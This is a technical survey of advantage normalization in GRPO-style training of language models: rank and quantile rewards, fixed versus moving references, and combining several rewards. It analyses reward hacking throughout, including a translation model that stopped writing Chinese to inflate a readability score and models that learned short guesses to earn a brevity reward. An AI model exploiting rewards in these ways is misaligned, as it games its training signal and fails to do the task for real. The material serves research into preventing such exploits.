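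The exploit still has the highest advantage, so ranks slow its spread but don't stop it. Let p be the exploit's probability. In a large group, its GOPO advantage exceeds the average honest response's by 2, whatever p is. Under GRPO, if all honest responses score the same, the difference is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 10 at p = 1%. Suppose each step multiplies every response's probability by exp(0.1 × advantage), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. An exploit that starts at 1% passes 50% after 23 steps under GOPO and 13 under GRPO. One that starts at 12.5% passes 50% after 10 steps under GOPO and 9 under GRPO.

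### Near-ties and groups full of exploits

Suppose four responses score from 1.000 to 1.003 and four others from 0.000 to 0.003, in steps of 0.001. GRPO gives each of the first four an advantage of about +1 and each of the others about −1. GOPO spreads the first four from +0.29 to +2.00, so a gap of 0.001 between two of them counts as much as the gap of 0.997 between the lowest of them and the highest of the others.

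Choi and colleagues see this as a strength because it amplifies small but reliable differences in order. But order is least reliable when scores are close. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that the order is guaranteed to survive errors of up to η in each score only if the smallest gap between scores exceeds 2η. In this example, errors as small as 0.0005 remove that guarantee.

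A second weakness appears once most samples are exploits. In a group of seven exploits with similar scores and one honest response, GRPO gives all the exploits small positive advantages. GOPO preserves the differences between exploits just as it does between honest responses. It gives the strongest exploit +2.00 and the weakest −1.43, so training pushes the policy hard towards the most extreme version of the exploit.

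### What GOPO's experiments show

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The tasks included summarizing forum posts and open-ended chat, with rewards from publicly available reward models. GPT-5 compared responses from the GOPO-trained and GRPO-trained models after equal numbers of steps. It judged them on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the response that won on most of these five criteria won the comparison. The table shows GOPO's average win rates over all checkpoints and three sampling temperatures, with the range in parentheses.

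| Model | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55% (51–62%) | 51% (47–57%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% (46–60%) | 53% (47–60%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% (52–61%) | 53% (46–59%) |

The advantage is small but fairly consistent, especially on summaries. GOPO also matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps, such as 250 instead of 500 for the smallest model on summaries. When GPT-5 compared these earlier GOPO checkpoints with the final GRPO models, GOPO won 50% to 53% of the time.

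Part of the gain may come from larger steps. The mean squared advantage is 1 under GRPO and

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

under GOPO. For G = 8 this is 1.71, so a typical GOPO advantage is 31% larger. Adam would cancel much of a constant factor like this, but not its effect relative to the KL penalty. With the same β, the penalty is about a quarter weaker relative to GOPO's advantages. Choi and colleagues derive the ratio themselves and use it to explain why the KL divergence grew faster under GOPO.

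GOPO matches GRPO after roughly half the steps. Its larger advantages probably don't explain the whole difference, because a run that was only 31% faster would still need about three quarters of the steps. At equal numbers of steps, GOPO's policy has moved further from its starting point, which helps early in a run but can hurt later, once the policy begins to exploit the reward model. A comparison at equal KL divergence would be fairer, as would a GRPO run with every advantage multiplied by 1.31.

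A higher validation reward is also no evidence against reward hacking, because it comes from the same reward model as the training reward, and an exploit learned on the training prompts can work just as well on new ones. GPT-5's judgments are more independent, but they compare two trained policies with each other, so both could be worse than the original model.

The best evidence comes from IFEval, a benchmark that uses fixed rules to check whether a response follows instructions such as avoiding commas. GOPO's best checkpoint beat GRPO's at every sampling temperature. However, comparing only the best checkpoints doesn't show whether performance declined later in training.

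### Models that rank a whole group

A trainer can also replace the scoring model with one that ranks. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) propose RLRR in *From Absolute to Relative*. Its Ranking Reward Model reads several responses together and outputs their order. To train this model, they placed correct answers above incorrect ones and ordered the answers within each group by an ordinary reward model's scores. Where those scores contradicted the known answers, a stronger language model supplied the order. Because part of the training order comes from the ordinary reward model, the ranking model can inherit that model's biases, including a preference for an exploit.

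For open-ended writing, RLRR's reward falls evenly from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst. If the trainer then divides by the standard deviation, as in ordinary GRPO, the advantages in a group of eight run from +1.53 to −1.53. These are proportional to GOPO's advantages but smaller. Niu and colleagues converted the scores of two existing reward models to ranks in this way, which improved results in most domains of a writing benchmark. This suggests ranks help for reasons other than step size, although they describe the division as optional. Their own ranking model did best in most domains.

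For problems with checkable answers, RLRR adds a bonus to the verifier's reward:

τ · tanh(G/k − 1),

where k is the response's rank and τ sets the size of the bonus. Niu and colleagues introduced it because groups with both right and wrong answers fell below 40% late in training, and GRPO learns nothing from unanimous groups. In a group of eight, the bonuses for the first three ranks are 1.00τ, 0.995τ and 0.93τ, so the formula separates good responses from bad ones but barely separates the best from the second best.

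When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, dividing by the standard deviation cancels τ. For example, if all eight answers are wrong, the top-ranked one gets an advantage of +1.12 however small τ is. RLRR therefore caps the advantages of wrong answers and limits the penalties on right ones.

On mathematics and logic benchmarks, the bonus gave the most consistent gains, and RLRR's models used fewer tokens than those of any competing method. The ranks also favour shorter correct answers, so some of these gains may come from the preference for brevity.

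### Quantiles under a fixed reference policy

GOPO ranks a response against others from the current policy. Several methods instead compare it with responses from the model before training. The quantile reward of a response y is

Q(y) = probability that a response from π_ref scores no higher than y,

where π_ref is the reference model. Unlike the quantiles in the theory of evolution strategies, it is highest for the best responses. If the seven honest responses in the example group came from π_ref, the exploit and the best honest response would both get 1, and the worst honest response would get 1/7. The quantile thus acts like a ceiling that adjusts to each prompt, at the height of the best reference response.

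Apart from ties, the average quantile reward is the policy's win rate against π_ref. This objective stays fixed because π_ref does, whereas GOPO's objective changes at every step. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) estimates the quantiles from 100 reference responses per prompt. By its error bound, all the estimates for a prompt are within 0.14 of the true values with 95% probability. PPO with this reward gave about the same trade-off between win rate and KL divergence as GRPO. The paper also reports that converting rewards to quantiles reduced reward hacking.

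Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use quantiles to simplify the training itself. The ideal policy under a KL penalty is π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Estimating Z from raw scores can be hopeless. With normally distributed scores and β = 0.1, it would take about 10^40 samples. Quantile rewards avoid the problem because, if ties are rare, they are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under π_ref. Hence

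Z = ∫ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1), with u from 0 to 1.

Since Z is known, the trainer can compute a target probability for each response and fit the policy to it by ordinary regression, without sampling from the policy during training. With β = 0.1, the target is higher than the original probability only for responses that score above the 77th percentile of the reference model's responses.

In length-adjusted AlpacaEval comparisons, the method beat the best of three competitors by 1.4 and 2.8 points with a Llama model and roughly tied with a Mistral model. Two of the competitors learn from preference pairs and the third from score differences, so a comparison with GRPO is still missing. The method and the competitor that uses score differences both showed less bias towards long answers, so quantiles were not the cause.

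### Fixed and moving references

The formula for Z also limits how much more likely an exploit can become. No quantile exceeds 1, so the ideal policy multiplies a response's original probability by at most exp(1/β)/Z, which is almost exactly 1/β. With β = 0.1, no response can become more than about ten times as likely as it was under π_ref. With raw scores and the same β, an exploit that scores 5 points higher than another response would have its odds against that response multiplied by e^50.

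This protection depends on the fixed reference. Suppose the trainer keeps the KL penalty towards π_ref but takes the quantiles from the current policy. Let F be the fraction of the policy's responses below some score, and u the fraction of the reference model's responses below it. When training settles, dF/du is proportional to exp(F/β), and the solution is

F = −β log( 1 − u(1 − exp(−1/β)) ).

For an exploit that makes up the top 0.1% of the reference model's responses, u = 0.999. With β = 0.1, this gives F = 0.69, so the exploit's final probability is 31% instead of 1%. As the policy improves, good honest responses fall to lower quantiles, while the exploit stays at the top.

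A reference that moves in stages has a similar effect. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to imitate best-of-N sampling, which can make a response at most N times as likely. In the iterative version, the policy learns to imitate the better of two responses from a reference, called the anchor. The anchor is then updated to the new policy, and the process repeats. If the policy matches its target exactly in each round, M rounds are equivalent to sampling the best of 2^M responses from the original model. The table shows how likely an exploit would become if it started at 0.1% and always ranked first.

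| Method | Largest possible increase | Exploit's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quantiles, β = 0.1 | 10 times | 1% |
| Fixed quantiles, β = 0.003 | 333 times | about 30% |
| Current policy's quantiles, β = 0.1 | 2,200 times | 31% |
| Best of 2, five rounds | 32 times | 3.2% |
| Best of 2, ten rounds | 1,024 times | 64% |

A fixed reference protects against exploits only if β is large enough, but many of the best models in the quantile-regression experiments used β = 0.003 or similarly weak penalties.

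A fixed reference also limits genuine improvement. Once most responses beat everything that π_ref produces, their quantiles are all close to 1 and provide little signal for further training. In Sessa and colleagues' summarization experiments, the reward levelled off in runs with a fixed reference but kept rising in runs with a moving one. That reward came from the same reward model the runs were optimizing against, so part of the later increase could have been exploitation. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre recommend updating the reference once the policy has improved well beyond it, which would also let exploits become more common.

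### Weights that favour the top

Linear ranks and plain quantiles give every improvement in rank equal weight. Top-heavy weights emphasize the highest ranks, where a reward model's scores are least trustworthy because a response can get there through high quality or a large error. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a response's expected quality is only half as far above average as its score. A response that exploits flaws in the reward model may be no better than average.

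In the example group, the top-heavy utilities of natural evolution strategies would give the exploit about twice the share of the update it gets under GOPO. For training with a fixed reference, Balashankar and colleagues recommend the reward exp(10u), where u is the quantile, when users will sample four responses and keep the best. Rescaled to between 0 and 1, with β = 0.1, this reward can make a response up to 88 times as likely, instead of 10. The exploit that started at 0.1% would reach about 8%.

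Sessa and colleagues, by contrast, conjecture that the reward log u is more robust to reward hacking because the logarithm mainly penalizes bad responses. Apart from ties, best-of-N sampling is the exact solution for this reward with a KL coefficient of 1/(N − 1). But log u and u have the same slope at u = 1, so they lead to nearly the same policy when β is small. For β = 0.1, the exploit ends at 1.1% with the logarithm and 1.0% without it.

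One reward in their final algorithm does flatten near the top. It penalizes a response by log 16 if it scores below both of two responses from the anchor, and is zero otherwise. For a response at quantile u of the anchor's scores, the average reward is −log 16 · (1 − u)². Moving from the bottom to the 10th percentile therefore raises the average reward by 0.53, compared with only 0.03 for moving from the 90th percentile to the top. However, the algorithm also imitates the better of the two anchor responses, which restores some of the incentive to move towards the top.

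In the gold-model experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, best-of-n sampling used only the order of the proxy's scores, and a larger n favored responses nearer the top of that order. The gold score still fell eventually, so using ranks alone does not prevent over-optimization. None of the studies of rank-based training described here repeats that test for different weights. Balashankar and colleagues found that exp(10u) raised win rates in best-of-four sampling by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries, but their judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it could share the smaller model's errors.

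Cui and colleagues compared several weightings in a system that trains a 1.5-billion-parameter student model to imitate GPT-5. A scoring network learns to tell the two models' responses apart, and its scores are the student's reward. The table gives a judge model's average scores on a test set of user conversations.

| Transform before standardization | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.40 |
| Extra reward for the top response | 46.44 |
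| Ranks, spaced like a normal distribution | 46.69 |
| z-scores raised to the power 1.5, keeping their signs | 47.36 |

The top-heavy rule gained almost nothing, and ranks gained less than a transform that enlarges the differences in score. This is a weak test of ranks, because Cui and colleagues had already trained the scoring network to space its scores like a normal distribution. It is also weak evidence about fixed reward models, because the scoring network kept learning from the student's latest responses and could correct an error that the student had begun to exploit. In the example group, raising the z-scores to the power 1.5 would shrink the gap between the best and worst honest responses from 0.36 to 0.22.

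## Normalizing several rewards together

So far each response has had a single score. In practice that score is often a sum of rewards from a verifier that checks correctness, a rule that checks format or length, and reward models that rate style or safety. The trainer usually multiplies each reward by a weight, adds the results and standardizes the total. The main alternative is to standardize each reward first and then add them.

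### Standardizing the sum or its parts

Suppose four responses to one prompt earn 1 or 0 for correctness, 1 to 7 for style, and 1 for being safe.

| Response | Correct | Style | Safe | Sum | Sum standardized | Parts standardized, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1.21 | −0.34 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 | +0.73 | +1.45 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −0.73 | −1.45 |
| D | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 | +1.21 | +0.34 |

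Style has a standard deviation of 2.24 and correctness only 0.5, so style dominates the sum, and D, a wrong answer, gets the highest advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that in a large group with uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. Here style and correctness are negatively correlated, which pushes the advantage's correlation with correctness below zero, to −0.24. Its correlation with style is 0.98.

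Dividing by σ scales all four advantages by the same factor, so it does not cause this. Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, would favour D just as strongly relative to the others.

When the responses in a group are all safe or all unsafe, the safety reward has no effect. It adds the same amount to every total, and centring removes that amount, however large the reward's weight is. The weight matters only when a group contains both safe and unsafe responses.

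Standardizing the parts first has the same effect in this group as multiplying correctness by 4.47, the ratio of the two standard deviations. Correctness and style then have equal influence, and B ranks highest.

*MO-GRPO* proposes this rule. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) add a final standardization over the whole batch, which keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. They argue that standardizing the sum discards information. With two responses and two right-or-wrong rewards, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, whereas separate standardization makes the advantages twice as large in the second case. Their other example, in which three responses each satisfy exactly one of two rewards, is less convincing. The totals tie, so standardizing the sum gives no update, but the two sets of z-scores are exact opposites and cancel under separate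 standardization too.

*BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, raises the related objection that responses with different strengths but equal total rewards get equal advantages. This is a flaw only if the reward weights don't reflect what the designer wants, because otherwise responses with equal totals are equally good.

### What separate standardization costs

In a large group, separate standardization gives a prompt the expected update

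Σ wₖ ∇mₖ / σₖ,

where wₖ, mₖ and σₖ are the weight, mean and standard deviation of reward k. For right-or-wrong rewards, each term is the gradient of wₖ · 2 arcsin √pₖ, so the method has a fixed effective objective. The standardized sum has none, because its σ depends on how often the rewards coincide. If two rewards each succeed half the time, the σ of their sum is 1 when they always succeed together, 0.71 when they are independent and 0 when exactly one of them always succeeds. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns about cases near this last extreme, where a tiny divisor turns noise into large advantages.

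Standardizing each reward separately removes any weighting the designer built into the rewards' original scales. In the earlier example of collisions and jerky turns, it would erase the ratio between the two penalties, and the designer would have to restate the priority as a weight on the z-scores. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, applies its weights after standardization. Ichihara and colleagues weight all rewards equally, and acknowledge that this is a problem when one reward measures safety and another style.

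Standardizing each reward separately also enlarges differences in a reward that hardly varies. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, seven have the right format, and the badly formatted one is correct. If the rewards are summed before standardizing, that response ties with the wrong but well-formatted ones, and all of them get −0.77. With separate standardization, the badly formatted correct response gets 1 − 2.65 = −1.65 and each wrong one gets −1 + 0.38 = −0.62, so a formatting error lowers the score more than a wrong answer does. With graded rewards, separate standardization enlarges noise in the same way, for each reward separately.

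### Translation and tool calling

Ichihara and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easy-to-read Chinese. One reward compared the translation's meaning with a reference, and the other measured readability. Under GRPO, the model learned to raise the readability score by not writing Chinese at all. In a second version of the experiment, the readability reward included a large penalty for text in the wrong language. The win rates against the original model are based on judgments by GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training.

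| Method | Not Chinese | Win rate | Not Chinese, with penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.7% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Standardizing each reward separately prevented the exploit, but repairing the reward worked nearly as well. In a similar experiment on Japanese, standardizing with fixed means and standard deviations estimated before training also prevented it. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that the rewards need comparable scales, but that the means and standard deviations don't have to be computed from each group.

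The method also benefited from luck, because the exploitable reward happened to have the larger spread and equalizing the spreads reduced its influence. If that reward had started with the smaller spread, the same step would have increased its influence.

Giving conflicting rewards equal influence can also prevent progress on any of them. When Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that favoured long responses with a reward for matching a reference length, training a Qwen model with MO-GRPO barely changed either reward. They regard this as the right outcome for conflicting goals, though a designer might have preferred some progress on one of them.

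Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model must name the right functions and fill in their parameters. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 1 or 0. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with four responses per prompt and averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.9% | 4.7% |
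| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The 0% is surprising because the division doesn't change the balance between correctness and format within any one group. Liu and colleagues attribute it to unstable training, but a difference between groups may explain it better. Suppose one of four responses has the right format and all four get the same correctness score. The well-formatted response gets an advantage of 1.73 with the division and 0.75 without it. In another group, where two responses score 3 for correctness and two score −3, the advantages are ±1 with the division and ±3 without it. The division therefore makes format in the first group count about seven times as much relative to correctness in the second. Without it, the format reward may have been too weak to learn from.

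### A small bonus takes over

Enlarging a small reward probably helped in the tool-calling experiment. But in Wang's household tasks, where agents earned a small bonus for accurate predictions, enlarging that bonus destroyed the policy.

Wang's bonus looked safe because its total over an episode cannot exceed 0.1 in size. Step t earns λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), where λ = 0.1 and Φₜ, between 0 and 1, is the accuracy of the prediction at that step. When these bonuses are summed over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving λ times the difference between the last and first accuracies.

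But the implementation standardized the rewards of individual steps, where gains and losses don't cancel. If accuracy alternates between 0 and 1, successive steps earn +0.1 and −0.1. The episode's total stays near zero, but the step rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, so standardizing them gives every step an advantage of about +1 or −1.

The division also cancels λ, which is why a tenfold smaller bonus did just as much damage. If d is a step's change in accuracy, then in a group where every attempt fails and only the bonus varies, the advantage is

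A = λ(d − mean of d) / (λσ_d + 0.000001),

where the last number is the constant that prevents division by zero. With σ_d = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, λσ_d is still a thousand times larger than that constant, so it hardly matters. A penalty for invalid actions also varied within these groups, and could have set the divisor if it had varied more than the bonus.

The collapse was self-reinforcing. As agents moved towards predictable situations, they succeeded less often, so more groups contained no success and the bonus alone decided their advantages. In one run that Wang tracked, such groups eventually made up the whole batch. Removing the division after the collapse did not restore the policy, presumably because there were no successes left to reinforce. The table shows success rates late in training for a 4-billion-parameter model.

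| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 49.5% |
| GRPO with bonus | 1.0% |
| Bonus withdrawn early in training | 40.1% |
| Groups with no success skipped | 39.6% |
| Bonus standardized separately | 31.2% |
| Bonus, centring only | 51.6% |
| No bonus, centring only | 52.6% |

Separate standardization avoided the collapse because λ now multiplied the bonus's z-score after the division, so it no longer cancelled. It still did harm, since in a fuller evaluation two such runs reached 27.9% and 32.1%, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for matching runs without the bonus. Centring alone was safe, but the last two rows suggest that the bonus never helped. Runs with PPO, a leave-one-out baseline or batch-wide standardization also avoided the collapse, so the danger seems specific to dividing by a group's own spread.

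### When one reward is easier to earn

*Multi-Reward Hacking* studies a more general imbalance, between a primary reward that is hard to earn and an auxiliary one that is easy. Li and colleagues compare two strategies. A shortcut, such as a bare guess, always earns the auxiliary reward for brevity and is correct with probability η. An honest attempt earns both rewards with probability η, and otherwise is correct with probability ρ but too long. If each reward is worth 1 point, the shortcut's expected total exceeds the honest attempt's by

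(1 + η) − (2η + (1 − η)ρ) = (1 − η)(1 − ρ).

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the shortcut earns 1.10 points and the honest attempt 1.01, although the shortcut is correct 10% of the time and the honest attempt 91%. Li and colleagues prove that expected GRPO updates then lead to the shortcut from any starting policy, and that the same holds for Dr. GRPO and the exact policy gradient. This happens because the summed reward gives a short wrong answer the same score as a long correct one, not because of normalization.

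Normalization limits how much a smaller brevity weight can help. On a hard prompt, a group may contain no correct answer. Its totals are then either zero or the brevity weight, so dividing by σ cancels the weight, just as it cancelled Wang's λ. The table gives the largest brevity weight, as a fraction of the correctness weight, at which training still settles on honest attempts. Li and colleagues computed the GRPO columns for groups of eight in which no response can be both correct and short.

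| Success rate of an honest attempt (ρ) | Centring only | GRPO, starting mostly honest | GRPO, starting mostly with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

The division widens the range of safe weights on easy prompts and narrows it on hard ones. At ρ = 0.2, GRPO selects the shortcut from either start even when brevity is weighted a thousandth as much as correctness. A real training set mixes easy and hard prompts, so no single weight is safe for all of them.

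Li and colleagues then trained language models on mathematics problems with two auxiliary rewards. One rewarded responses under 200 tokens. The other was deliberately flawed because it rewarded negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved a new problem in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | With brevity reward | With negative-answer reward |
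|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Equal sum, GRPO | 22.0% | 4.1% |
| Equal sum, Dr. GRPO | 21.2% | 3.9% |
| Parts standardized (MO-GRPO) | 21.7% | 2.1% |
| 90% correctness, 10% auxiliary, GRPO | 21.3% | 61.6% |
| Trust-anchored gating | 58.1% | 63.2% |

When a brevity reward was added with equal weight, responses shrank to nine tokens, enough for a guess in the required template. MO-GRPO did no better, because both rewards were already on the same scale and the problem was how easily the model could earn one of them. The 10% weight prevented the negative-answer exploit in this model but not in a 1.7-billion-parameter one, which ended at 4.0%.

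Trust-anchored gating, the proposed defence, gives the auxiliary reward only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length, a long correct one gets 1/2, and a short correct one gets 1. A group of wrong answers therefore has no reward differences for the division to enlarge. The gated model's responses were 44% shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone, but its accuracy was about 5 points lower.

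To choose which reward acts as the gate, Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that moves the policy least from its starting point. They reason that an exploitable reward pulls the policy towards responses it would almost never have produced. This method selected correctness in every setting they tried. But a reward that never varies would move the policy least of all, so the test can't replace judgment about what the rewards measure. Gating also doesn't protect against flaws in the verifier.

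Liu and colleagues arrived at nearly the same reward in a different way. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses ran over, so they gave that reward only to correct answers. The correctness and length rewards then add up to 0, 1 or 2, twice the gated values. On AIME, a set of competition problems, this change raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO. Only the 57.7% exceeds the model's score before training, which was 55.4%. The share of overlong responses also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% under GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% under GDPO.

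### Safety priorities in driving

A gate controls which rewards count within a group, but not how much weight one group gets relative to another. *Plan-R1* shows this difference in a driving planner. Its reward multiplies a weighted sum of comfort, speed compliance and progress by a set of safety checks, so a collision cancels the other rewards and safety already has priority.

After pretraining, however, almost 80% of the groups contained no safety violation. Only the less important goals varied in those groups, yet under GRPO their advantages were at least as large as those in groups with a collision. The table compares GRPO with *Plan-R1*'s fixed constant, using simulated driving scores out of 100, where higher is better.

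| Training | Collision avoidance | Speed compliance | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 94.8 | 96.6 | 91.6 | 85.6 |
| GRPO | 93.9 | 99.7 | 94.1 | 88.7 |
| Centring and a fixed constant | 97.3 | 99.5 | 91.9 | 91.2 |

GRPO improved the overall score, but collision avoidance fell by about a point. That drop is small enough to be noise, but the 3.4-point gap between the two trained planners is less likely to be. Using the fixed constant eliminated nearly all of GRPO's gain in progress, a trade-off that matches the priorities written into the reward.
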